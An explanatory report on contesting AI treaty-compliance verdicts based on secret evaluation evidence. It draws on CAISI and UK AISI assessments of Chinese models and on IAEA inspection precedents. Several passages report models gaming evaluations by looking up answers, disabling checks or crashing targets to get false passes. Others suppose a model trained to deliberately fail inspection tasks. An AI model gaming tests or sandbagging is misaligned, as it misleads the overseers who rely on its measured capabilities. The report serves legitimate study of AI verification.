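# How a state accused on secret AI test evidence could contest the verdict: cleared experts, neutral panels and observed re-runs

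## What is an AI compliance dispute, and what evidence is withheld?

An AI compliance dispute is a disagreement between states about whether an AI model breaks an agreement that binds them both. The agreement might forbid models that can carry out a cyberattack on their own or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Inspectors can count missiles and sample chemicals, but they can detect a model's capability only by giving it tasks and seeing how many it solves. An evaluation verdict is a conclusion from such tests that the model has or lacks a capability the agreement limits. The accusing state runs the tests, or holds the results, and alleges the breach. The accused state is the one whose model failed the inspection. Third parties are other governments, which must decide whether to believe the verdict.

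A dispute is hard to settle when the accusing state announces its verdict but withholds the tests, which it may have good reasons to do. The accused state must then answer a percentage it cannot check, and third parties can rely only on what the two governments say. No AI agreement in force appears to combine a capability limit with a procedure for contesting a finding, so any account of such a dispute must be inferred from how governments test models today, outside any treaty.

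### How test results become a verdict

Most of the public detail comes from two government bodies: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is the US Commerce Department's testing centre, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

A verdict starts with the tasks the model is given. In a cyber evaluation, a typical task is a "capture the flag" challenge, where the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string. To find errors in the tasks, the accused state would need to see them and their reference solutions. Some tasks may be broken or may fall outside the class of activity that the agreement limits. Solutions may also have circulated online before the developer trained the model, in which case a pass shows memory more than skill.

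The tasks are also what the accusing state has most reason to hide. Google DeepMind (2026) compares the problem to an exam whose result nobody can fully trust if the test-taker has already seen the questions. To prevent this, the owner of a private test set keeps its tasks unpublished so that developers cannot train models on them. In a compliance dispute, a developer that knew the tasks could plausibly also train its model to deliberately fail them and so pass the next inspection.

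Tasks may also describe a hazard. The private sets in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model, include a collection of sensitive biological queries and thirty malicious cyber requests. But a dangerous subject does not always require secrecy. ExploitBench, which asks models to write attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, is public. It uses known vulnerabilities and gives the model the patch for each one.

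The model acts through software, usually called a scaffold or harness, which passes its commands to tools and returns the output until the task ends or the budget runs out. Small choices in this setup affect scores. CAISI ran its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 with a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, and found scores 5–10% lower without it. An accused state would want the exact prompts, tools and settings, and would check whether the model had outside help, such as a hint in the instructions or a purpose-built hacking tool that performs the hard step. If the accusing state's cyber agencies wrote that tool, they may not want to show it to a rival.

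The accused state could also question which model the software was running. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its parameters, and CAISI got its copy from a public website. With a closed model, the accusing state might have obtained its copy from an informant or by hacking, and proving that it tested the right file could expose the source. Governments already publish findings about foreign AI while keeping part of them secret. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a report on Chinese models in November 2026 that has a classified annex.

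Testers must then decide how many attempts the model gets and how long each may run. A model that solves a task on 20% of tries will succeed at least once in five tries about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so "can solve the task" is ambiguous until the agreement sets a rule for counting successes. The computing budget matters as much, and UK AISI reports that raising the usual caps on computing power changes the measured capability. The accused state would need the counting rule, the budget and a log of every run, including runs that the testers discarded. Testers have little reason to hide the rule or the budget, and both institutes routinely publish them.

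Grading is mostly automatic, and it produces false passes, in which the grader marks a task as solved although the model did not validly solve it. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the centre's old test records for false passes. They found models looking up answers on the internet, switching off the checks meant to fail bad code, and crashing a target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. They report that at least 4.8% of the logs from one internal cyber benchmark contained successes that came from such crashes. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in 2026.

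Catching a false pass requires reading the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the model did. The transcript is probably the most useful evidence an accused state could ask for, but it is awkward to hand over because it reveals the task and, when the model succeeds, may contain a working attack.

The next step is aggregation, which combines the results on individual tasks into a verdict. A simple verdict reports the share of tasks solved. To compare models across many tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It assumes that model *i* solves task *j* with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's capability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Software then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the grid of results. An accused state could check this step with only the grid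 and the weights. The accusing state could label the tasks by number and reveal almost nothing about their content, although releasing task-by-task results would show which tasks are hard for the model.

The last step compares the result with the limit. Both sides can read the agreement, so the remaining questions are how well the private tasks represent the class it names, and who gets the benefit of the doubt when the margin of error includes the limit. An accused state can argue the second point in public, but to argue the first it needs to see the tasks or have someone it trusts see them.

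Another, less respectable reason for secrecy is that it hides bad work. Outsiders cannot tell a careful tester who withholds a dangerous test set from a careless one. Yet testers also have a legitimate need for secrecy, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods serve model owners better than evaluators, whose secrets they protect poorly.

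Partial disclosure falls between publishing everything and publishing only a number. It lets chosen people see or check the evidence without releasing it to the public, and it could take three forms. The accusing state could use cleared experts, who are nationals of the accused state that it vets and allows to see the secret material under restrictions. It could show all the evidence to a neutral panel of experts from several states, who would report a conclusion but keep the material secret. Or it could hold an observed re-run, repeating the test while representatives of the accused state, or others, watch.

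### CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The nearest real case involved no treaty. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on 1 May CAISI (2026) announced that the model lagged the frontier by about 8 months. It performed about as well on CAISI's tests as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier. CAISI based the estimate on nine benchmarks in five domains, and ran several US models on the same benchmarks.

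| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Yes | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
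| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek's model scores higher than Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. It is one point behind on GPQA-Diamond, five behind on SWE-Bench Verified, and 14 to 17 behind on the other three tests. Those three include the two non-public tests. One is PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles that belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation.

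CAISI took two precautions that an accused state would also want. First, it committed to its overall suite of benchmarks in advance, so that it could not pick them after seeing the scores. This answers the most basic charge of cherry-picking, but CAISI pointed to no dated public record of the commitment, so outsiders have to take it on trust. Second, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, to rule out errors in how it was running the model. The two scores were 90% and 90.1%. The match is good evidence that the model itself was working properly, but much weaker evidence about the scaffold, which PortBench depends on and a multiple-choice test barely uses.

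On SWE-Bench Verified, where the scaffold does affect the score, CAISI reported 74% and DeepSeek reported 80.6%. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks the likely cause is differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. Two competent testers therefore got results almost seven points apart, even though the tasks and the model were public.

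DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also gave a different estimate of the lag, putting the model's reasoning about 3 to 6 months behind the leading models. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's published scores as placing it level with models only about 2 months old. DeepSeek's own estimate was more modest, and the difference between its 3 to 6 months and CAISI's 8 is smaller than CAISI's comparison implies.

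The best-argued public objection came two weeks later from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models. Florian Brand, who wrote most of the passage, traced the large gap to the same three benchmarks. PortBench was private to CAISI. CAISI had run only a subset of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest statistically, and it had scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand also objected to the simple scaffold, since developers train their models to work in richer ones. He cited an index from the research group Epoch AI on which the gap had stayed at roughly 3 to 7 months. Nathan Lambert agrees that the benchmarks are imperfect but thinks the closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

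A Hacker News commenter, ollin, put the suspicion more bluntly, writing that US models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". ollin offered this as the less charitable of two readings and preferred the other, that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests.

Brand is right about how much rests on a few tests. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Counting only the nine benchmarks, the three that Brand names carry about half the total weight. Outsiders could not repeat CAISI's full result on any of those three without data or scoring details that CAISI had not released with it. The blunt version of the objection goes too far, though, because PortBench is the only one of the nine that outsiders needed the US government's permission to run. CAISI describes CTF-Archive as public, and a private foundation holds ARC-AGI-2.

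Later results suggest that the choice of tasks matters more than any bias in the tester. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put V4 Pro about 5 months behind the frontier on short cyber tasks, but below a model 7 months older on a long simulated attack. UK AISI said its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. The gap varies more in DeepSeek's own figures. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that V4 Pro scored 87.9% against 89.1% for Anthropic's Opus 5 on one version of a test of command-line work, but 12.4% against 51.8% on a later version.

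Unseen tasks do not always favour American models either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 exercise in which the Israeli firm A Security built new practice targets that no model could have trained on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first of seven models, ahead of entrants from Google, xAI and OpenAI, although a vendor's test with 14 planted flaws per target is limited evidence.

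None of this will reassure a government that suspects the tester's motives, and CAISI's political superiors have given such a government grounds for suspicion. In September 2025, CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek that also relied partly on private benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". An accusing state in a treaty dispute would have at least as large a stake in the result as the United States had in that evaluation.

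The comparison with a treaty dispute fails in one respect, because DeepSeek's defenders complained that its score was too low, and an accused state would complain that its score was too high. The plain scaffold and tight budget that Brand dislikes would favour an accused state, since a model that crosses a limit under those conditions would probably cross it by more under better ones. Such a state should look for false passes, leaked solutions, outside help in the scaffold, and tasks easier than the agreement's class.

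### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026 two governments jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July, and a week later UK AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found the model's cyber capabilities well below those of the strongest US models but above those of GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

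Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 tasks. The institutes also ran it ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and finished the attack once.

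That single success shows why the counting rule matters. Kimi K3 would breach an agreement that forbade models that *can* complete such an attack, but would easily comply with one that forbade only models that succeed more than half the time. So would nearly every other model, since the two best succeeded in 6 and 7 out of 10 attempts. The institutes interpret the result as showing that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks when directed to and given initial access. They also list what the simulation lacks, including active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms.

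UK AISI and CAISI called the work preliminary and disclosed its limits. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their tests. Their overall cyber estimate for it has a wider margin of error than for other models because it is based on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 scores 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment from earlier the same month, and the joint assessment does not explain the difference. The difference had no consequences here, but the two scores would fall on opposite sides of a legal limit set at 23%.

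A second government's backing makes a finding somewhat more credible, because both governments would have to take part in a fabrication. But the UK and the US are close partners in AI testing, so Beijing is unlikely to regard one as an independent check on the other.

Neither assessment was a treaty finding. No agreement limited what DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3 could do, neither institute alleged a breach, and no government had a formal right to see the evidence or reply.

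### An invented case

An invented dispute makes the three forms of disclosure easier to compare. Two states have signed an agreement that forbids any model able to solve 50% or more of a defined class of cyber tasks. The accusing state tests a model from the other state on 200 private tasks and records 116 passes, or 58%. It publishes the score but withholds the tasks and transcripts. The accused state denies the breach and says the model solves 41% of the tasks in that state's own tests.

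If the 200 tasks are a fair sample of the class, the 95% interval around the accusing state's result is 0.58 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or about 51% to 65%. The whole interval is above the limit, but only just. It accounts for chance in which tasks were sampled, but not for a faulty grader, a scaffold that helps too much, or tasks from outside the class.

Fairly few such errors would weaken or reverse the finding of a breach. Removing 3 of the 116 passes would put the bottom of the interval below 50%, and removing 17 would lower the score itself to 49.5%, which is within the limit. If false passes occurred at the rate Hamin and Edelman found on CAISI's internal cyber benchmark, about 10 of the 200 runs would be false passes. The score would then drop to 53%, with an interval from 46% to 60%. On this evidence, a breach would still be more likely than not, but no longer clear.

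The accused state's 41% does not settle the dispute either. That state might have used harder tasks, a smaller budget or a different version of the model, or it might have had the model hold back. Both states could be reporting honestly, since they ran different tests. Somebody outside the accusing state has to look at the tasks and transcripts behind the 58% to find out whether it includes no false passes, or 3, or 17.

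## What happens when an accused state is not given the evidence?

From about 2005 until December 2015, Iran disputed a collection of documents that it could look at in part but could not keep. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes around the world, called them the "alleged studies" documentation. The roles in this nuclear weapons dispute resemble those in an AI compliance dispute. The United States and other governments supplied evidence, Iran denied it, and the other members of the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors had to decide whom to believe. The main difference is that an international agency, the IAEA, assessed the evidence itself and put the case to Iran, although the suppliers decided what the agency could show.

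### What Iran saw

A member state made the documents known to the Agency in 2005, according to IAEA (2011). The Agency did not name the state in that report, but AFP described the material as mainly US intelligence and repeated the common account that it came from a laptop smuggled out of Tehran.

The documents purported to describe three kinds of work. The "green salt" project would have turned uranium dioxide into uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate step towards either reactor fuel or a bomb. Other papers covered high explosives, including detonators that fire almost simultaneously and a hemispherical charge that could compress a nuclear core. The rest described changes to the nose of the Shahab-3 missile to hold a new payload, allegedly a nuclear warhead. Uranium processing and such detonators have other uses, so the case for a weapons programme depended heavily on papers linking the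 three projects.

In August 2007 Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed a work plan for settling the open questions. Iran later quoted its terms in a note that the Agency circulated as *Communications dated 18 March 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (2013). The Agency would give Iran "access to the documentation it has", and Iran would reply with an assessment "upon receiving all related documents". The two sides argued for years over the difference between having access to a document, which can mean reading it on a screen in a meeting room, and receiving it, which means getting a copy to take home.

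The Agency showed Iran some of the material on 3–5 February 2008, and Iran declined to look at the rest of what it was offered. The suppliers cleared more on 15 February. A week later, the Agency complained in its next report that Iran had not yet responded. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told AFP that the clearance had come too late and that Iran had seen only "unauthenticated copies". The Agency presented more of the material, including what Iran had declined to see, at meetings in April and May.

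MCIS CNS's *Documents Relating to Iran (Islamic Republic of)* (2010), a compilation by two research centres, includes the Agency's May 2008 report, which lists 18 documents that the Agency had shown to Iran. They include a one-page flowsheet for making green salt, an 11-page report on tests of about 500 detonators and a 48-page design report on an "explosive control system". The documents with a stated length total 231 pages, and there were also four presentations and a short film clip. The Agency later put the whole collection at over a thousand pages, so Iran had probably seen only part of it.

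The Agency had received much of the material only as electronic files and had no authority to give Iran copies. In a statement carried in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, Iran blamed the United States for refusing permission.

The most important evidence Iran did not receive concerned the links between the projects. Other governments had shown the Agency documents connecting the green salt work to the missile, but the Agency had no copies to give Iran. Iran replied, correctly, that it could not assess documents it had not seen.

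Iran gave its overall answer in May 2008, in a 117-page assessment that called the documents forged. Iran argued that electronic files are easy to alter, that the missile reports were incomplete and differed in structure, and that a green salt project made no sense for a country that already had the technology for its declared conversion plant. It conceded that some names of people, places and organisations were correct, and that it had fired two or three fast detonators within about a microsecond of each other, though it said this was for civil and conventional military purposes.

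ElBaradei (2008) said in June, in his *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, that releasing the documents that would not help anyone build a weapon, including those on the links, would clearly help the investigation. In September he called on the supplier states to let the Agency share the documents with Iran. He said in the same speech that Iran should specify which information was true, which was fabricated and which concerned non-nuclear work, and should support its answers with records and access to people.

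His demand on Iran was reasonable, since Iran could know whether a workshop existed or who had worked there without a copy of a document. But it needed a copy to test whether a signature, a date or a handwritten note was genuine.

### Why the Agency believed the documents

In November 2011 the Agency published a detailed annex on Iran and judged the information behind it to be "overall, credible". The collection was large and technically complex, and it contained the kind of routine working letters that a real programme generates. Agency staff had met several times with the state that supplied it to ask what forensic checks had been made and where the material came from. More than ten member states had provided other information, such as travel, financial and procurement records, that tended to be consistent with it. The Agency also had its own evidence, including satellite images and an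 interview with a leading figure in the smuggling network that had helped Iran develop centrifuges. Iran itself had confirmed some details.

These are good reasons to think that nobody invented the collection from scratch, but they are weaker proof that any particular page was genuine, because a competent forger would use real names and places. The other states' records count as corroboration only if those states got them by separate routes, which outsiders could not check. In its note in the IAEA circular, Iran claimed that everything came from hostile sources and objected that the Agency had reached its judgement without giving Iran the documents to test.

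People inside the Agency had disagreed too. ISIS (2009), a Washington research institute on nuclear weapons, published excerpts from an internal Agency paper that found the information detailed and generally consistent, although the Agency had not approved the paper. *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (Global Issues, 2014), an article by a critic of the allegations, reports that ElBaradei resisted US and European pressure to publish the material in an annex. It cites a former inspector, Robert Kelley, as saying that ElBaradei doubted a two-page plan in Farsi for developing a neutron initiator, the part that starts a bomb's chain reaction, because the plan had no chain of custody, identifiable source or official markings. ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, published the annex.

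In at least one case, the Agency could compare a document with Iran's original. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), also a critic's account, describes a letter with handwritten notes on the Agency's copy. Iran produced the original, which had no notes, and Soltanieh recalled that the Agency's team accepted it as authentic. Iran took the difference as a sign of forgery, while the Agency thought the original tied the collection to Iran.

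The Agency had a point, since whoever assembled the collection apparently had access to a real Iranian letter. But either an Iranian official or a forger could have added the notes to a copy. To find out which, the two sides would have needed to know where the annotated copy had been, and only the supplier could tell them that.

### How the dispute ended

Between January 2012 and May 2013, Iran and the Agency held ten rounds of talks without result. Iran said it would submit its evidence only after it received the documents. It also complained that slides the Agency had marked "NEW" in a January 2012 presentation contained old material. By Iran's account, Agency staff said the country holding the documents was refusing to cooperate.

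The July 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers gave Iran and the Agency a reason to resolve the old questions, and on the same day they signed a road map for doing so by the end of the year. Iran sent written explanations in August. The Agency replied in September with questions that followed the 2011 annex section by section, setting out each allegation, what it had learned since and what it wanted to know. Experts from both sides met in Iran on seven days, and Agency staff visited several places, including the Parchin military complex, where the arrangement included environmental sampling. IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) mentions no handover of the underlying documents, so Iran apparently answered without them.

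The Agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities took place later. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills. The Agency had no credible indications that such work took place after 2009, or that any nuclear material was diverted in connection with it.

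Parts of the documents proved accurate. Agency staff visited two workshops and found that they matched the documents' descriptions, and Iran showed a video of a third, which had closed. Iran also confirmed much of the Agency's information about the organisations involved, but denied that they formed a weapons programme. On other subjects, such as the warhead's firing system and preparations for a nuclear test, the Agency had received nothing new since 2011 and could add little.

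The Agency judged the green salt process to be technically flawed and of low quality compared with what Iran already had, which resembled an argument Iran had made in 2008. The flaws could reflect a clumsy forgery or poor work by a small secret team, and the Agency did not call the document false. Iran's forgery claim failed as a general defence, but the Agency did not rule in its assessment on whether each document was authentic.

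On 15 December 2015 the IAEA Board adopted the resolution *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), in which it noted the assessment and stated that completing the road map "closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran's Nuclear Past, Not its Future* reports that the six powers had agreed a draft before the meeting. Iran had threatened to hold back on parts of the nuclear deal unless the Board ended the investigation, according to AFP's *UN watchdog decides to close Iran nuclear bomb probe* (2015). The vote is therefore better evidence of how much governments wanted the deal than of what they thought of the documents.

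### Satellite images of North Korea

In February 1993 the IAEA's Board viewed secret US satellite photographs in a closed session before deciding what to do about North Korea. The Agency's analysis of samples had already suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had declared. The photographs showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium the country had made.

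On 25 February the Board called on North Korea to let inspectors into both sites. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. It also objected to the Agency's use of intelligence from a hostile state. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its inspection agreement and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

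The North Korean case was easier to present than Iran's. The photographs showed places that inspectors could ask to visit, and the Agency had its own laboratory results, so Board members did not have to rely on the United States alone. They could also confirm that North Korea had refused access.

### What withholding evidence costs

When an accused state cannot study the evidence, errors in it may go uncorrected. The case against Iran contained some errors. In 2011 the Agency said that a large explosives experiment had taken place in "the region of" Marivan, but by 2015 it had decided that the experiment took place at a location called "Marivan". Iran says that it proposed a visit to Marivan in 2012 and that the Agency refused. The Agency also decided that one indicator of work on neutron sources was weaker than it had thought.

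Iran might have exposed these mistakes sooner if it had been given the documents, but this is a guess. The Agency made both corrections itself, and neither overturned its main conclusion. It made another correction using evidence that both sides could examine. In 2011 it measured uranium at an Iranian laboratory and found 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg that Iran had declared. Iran supplied more information, and in 2014 the Agency concluded that the amount at issue was within the normal uncertainty of such measurements. The North Korean case doesn't show whether withholding evidence delays corrections, because inspectors did not get the access that could have shown whether analysts had misread the photographs.

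Withholding evidence also gives a guilty state an excuse, and the Iranian case supports this point more strongly. Iran declined to view some of the documents in February 2008, later refused to answer unless it was given them, and then answered in 2015, apparently without them. Some of its answers were poor even when it needed only its own files. In 2014 it said its fast detonators were a response to explosives accidents, and listed five. The Agency found that the accidents did not fit the timing of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it.

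Iran also had other reasons to resist. It argued that missiles and conventional explosives were outside the Agency's remit, it wanted to protect military sites, and it accused the Agency of leaking confidential information. It would probably have held back even with a full set of copies, but the suppliers' refusal gave it a complaint that ElBaradei partly endorsed. Western diplomats fairly replied that Iran had never identified which parts of the documents were untrue, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear questions on Iran unresolved* reported in September 2008. But Soltanieh could still tell reporters at the same meeting that one member had accused another without presenting any documents. North Korea's conduct suggests that disclosure removes only that complaint. After the Board had seen the photographs, North Korea objected to where they came from and kept the inspectors out.

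The remaining problem is that third parties must judge the accuser's reputation when they cannot judge the evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times, most diplomats in September 2008 doubted that the Board could agree on a resolution against Iran that week. Iran could quote the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, which had complained that the Agency's reporting left out Iran's replies. Neither fact shows that governments disbelieved the documents, since many had political and commercial reasons to avoid a confrontation.

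The United States may have deserved more trust than Iran gave it. In November 2007 its intelligence agencies published a judgement, reprinted by MCIS CNS, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003. A government inventing a case for more pressure would have had little reason to publish that. The Arms Control Association notes that the Agency's 2015 findings largely agreed with such estimates. But the Agency had drawn partly on information from the same governments, so its findings do not independently confirm the estimates.

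The Security Council could act without deciding who was right about the documents. Its sanctions resolution of March 2008 rested mainly on Iran's refusal to suspend uranium enrichment, which inspectors could verify at declared plants. North Korea's refusal of access and its announced withdrawal were just as visible in 1993, so the Board's quick decision cannot show how much the photographs persuaded anyone.

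In an AI dispute, third parties might see no such conduct. In the invented case, the accusing state's 58% score is the whole allegation, so that state would probably lose more support by refusing to show how it got the score than the United States lost by the same refusal over Iran. The accused state would also have a better excuse than Iran, which could at least check the allegations against its own workshops and personnel records.

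## What does IAEA managed access protect?

The governments that supplied the documents about Iran decided for themselves what Iran could see. Nuclear inspectors follow agreed rules for a related problem, in which the inspected state has legitimate secrets. Under these rules, called managed access, inspectors accept limits that protect a site's secrets but still let them answer their question.

The IAEA's version of managed access is Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that the Agency's Board approved in 1997 and that states adopt one by one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme, part of it at the same research centre as a reactor they regularly inspected. As Hirsch explains in *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (2004), the protocol let inspectors into many more places, including factories that hold no nuclear material. Article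 7 was partly a response to industrial countries' worries about what inspectors might see there.

### Which secrets count

Article 7, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), lets a state ask for limits on a visit for only three reasons: to stop the spread of information that would help others make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. The Agency must agree arrangements when a state asks, but those arrangements may not stop the Agency from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

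The member states that negotiated the text in 1996 and 1997 argued mostly about the list of reasons for managed access. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the dispute through the meeting records. The Agency's staff had proposed only safety and commercial secrets. Belgium added physical protection, and Germany added weapons-relevant technology such as uranium centrifuges.

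Germany also wanted managed access to cover "classified" information, and Australia wanted it to cover national security. The Netherlands objected that a state could call anything classified. The United States warned against making everything subject to managed access, and the Agency's staff said that wider access would mean little without a list of permitted reasons. Australia later questioned the phrase "national security interests" because governments could interpret it differently, and the final text includes neither term.

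The negotiators also let the state decide which items belong in a permitted category, so it can declare a machine commercially sensitive and cover it without proving the claim. The Agency decides which activities it needs to carry out, so the state cannot decide that the inspectors have seen enough. Greece wanted the article to state the Agency's power explicitly, but the chairman thought this unnecessary because everyone already understood it.

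The United States obtained broader terms for itself. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it had no duty to accept inspections and joined the system voluntarily. Secretary of State Colin Powell sent the president an analysis of the US version, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). That version lets the United States refuse access wherever it decides inspectors would reach activities of direct national security significance, and nobody can overrule that decision.

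### How a visit works

Suppose a state has declared a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, and the Agency notices that the declared output does not match another country's import figures. The Agency must give the state a chance to explain the mismatch before it asks for a visit, unless the delay would defeat the visit's purpose. Even if it asks for the visit first, it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain.

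If the Agency finds the explanation unconvincing, it sends written notice at least 24 hours before a visit, giving its reasons and listing what the inspectors plan to do. When inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there, the Agency can give as little as two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. In field trials, inspectors got into such buildings within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases.

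The state then asks for managed access, perhaps because the design of one machine is a trade secret and would also help another country enrich uranium. At a workshop like this, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, and read production and shipping records. The two sides might agree to keep the machine covered while inspectors compare those records with the finished parts on the shelves. State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. A state may tell the Agency in advance which places are sensitive, but Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the records they reviewed about how the two sides should settle such limits at short notice.

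If the state cannot let the inspectors into the workshop at all, it must without delay make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means. It might bring the records and a sample of the parts to another building. States do not have this option for buildings on a declared nuclear site, where they must provide access.

Afterwards, the Agency has 60 days to tell the state what the inspectors did. It must report the results within 30 days of establishing them, and it sends the state its overall conclusions once a year.

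Inspectors can reach a conclusion even when their access is limited. In 2014, Iran gave the IAEA managed access to its Gchine uranium mine under a separate cooperation agreement. The IAEA judged that the work there was consistent with what Iran had declared, and that the mine could not have produced a substantial amount of nuclear material before 2006.

### Techniques from chemical inspections

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are closer to an AI accusation. In a challenge inspection, one member state names a site in another and alleges a breach. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the rules from the Convention's verification annex. The accuser must specify its concern and supply "all appropriate information", and the treaty organisation passes the request to the accused state. The accuser presumably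 judges what is appropriate, so the rule may not require it to disclose much when the information comes from spies.

The inspected state must provide access to the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and the inspection may last up to 84 hours. During that time the state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons in several ways:

- Staff can remove sensitive papers, put covers over equipment and displays, and log off computers.
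- The state can restrict the chemical analysis of samples, so that the instruments show only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present.
- It can offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a given number or percentage of the buildings and enter only those. They can do the same with the contents of a single building.
- In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to the most sensitive areas.

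The United States agreed nearly the same list with the IAEA for its own nuclear sites, but without random selection.

A state that covers something must make every reasonable effort to show that the covered item has nothing to do with the alleged breach. For example, it could lift part of the cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Unlike Article 7, these rules let a state protect national security, but it may not use that right to conceal a violation. The inspectors must also report how much access and cooperation they received, and whether it was enough to do their job. The accused state sees a draft of the final report and can ask for the removal of confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons.

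### The sampling at Parchin

The IAEA's investigation of Iran produced a more controversial compromise. The Agency suspected that Iran had tested explosive triggers for nuclear weapons in a building at the Parchin complex. Iran had applied the Additional Protocol only from December 2003 to February 2006, so in September 2015 the two sides used a separate, confidential arrangement. Iranian staff wiped surfaces there to collect dust, and the Agency took the samples to Vienna for analysis.

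Agency inspectors usually collect such samples themselves. Diplomats told the Associated Press that Iran had insisted on the compromise as a condition of any investigation at Parchin. Associated Press' *UN agency* (2015) describes the safeguards that the Agency listed. Video and still cameras recorded the work, GPS tracked it, and the Agency had to approve the places where the Iranians collected the samples.

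Varjoranta (2015), the IAEA's head of inspections, divided the sampling process into 12 elements in *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta* and said that Iranians had taken part in one. The Agency wrote the instructions, set requirements for the equipment, trained everyone involved, and started again if it lost track of a sample at any point. Varjoranta said that the Agency had cooperated in this way with over 40 member states.

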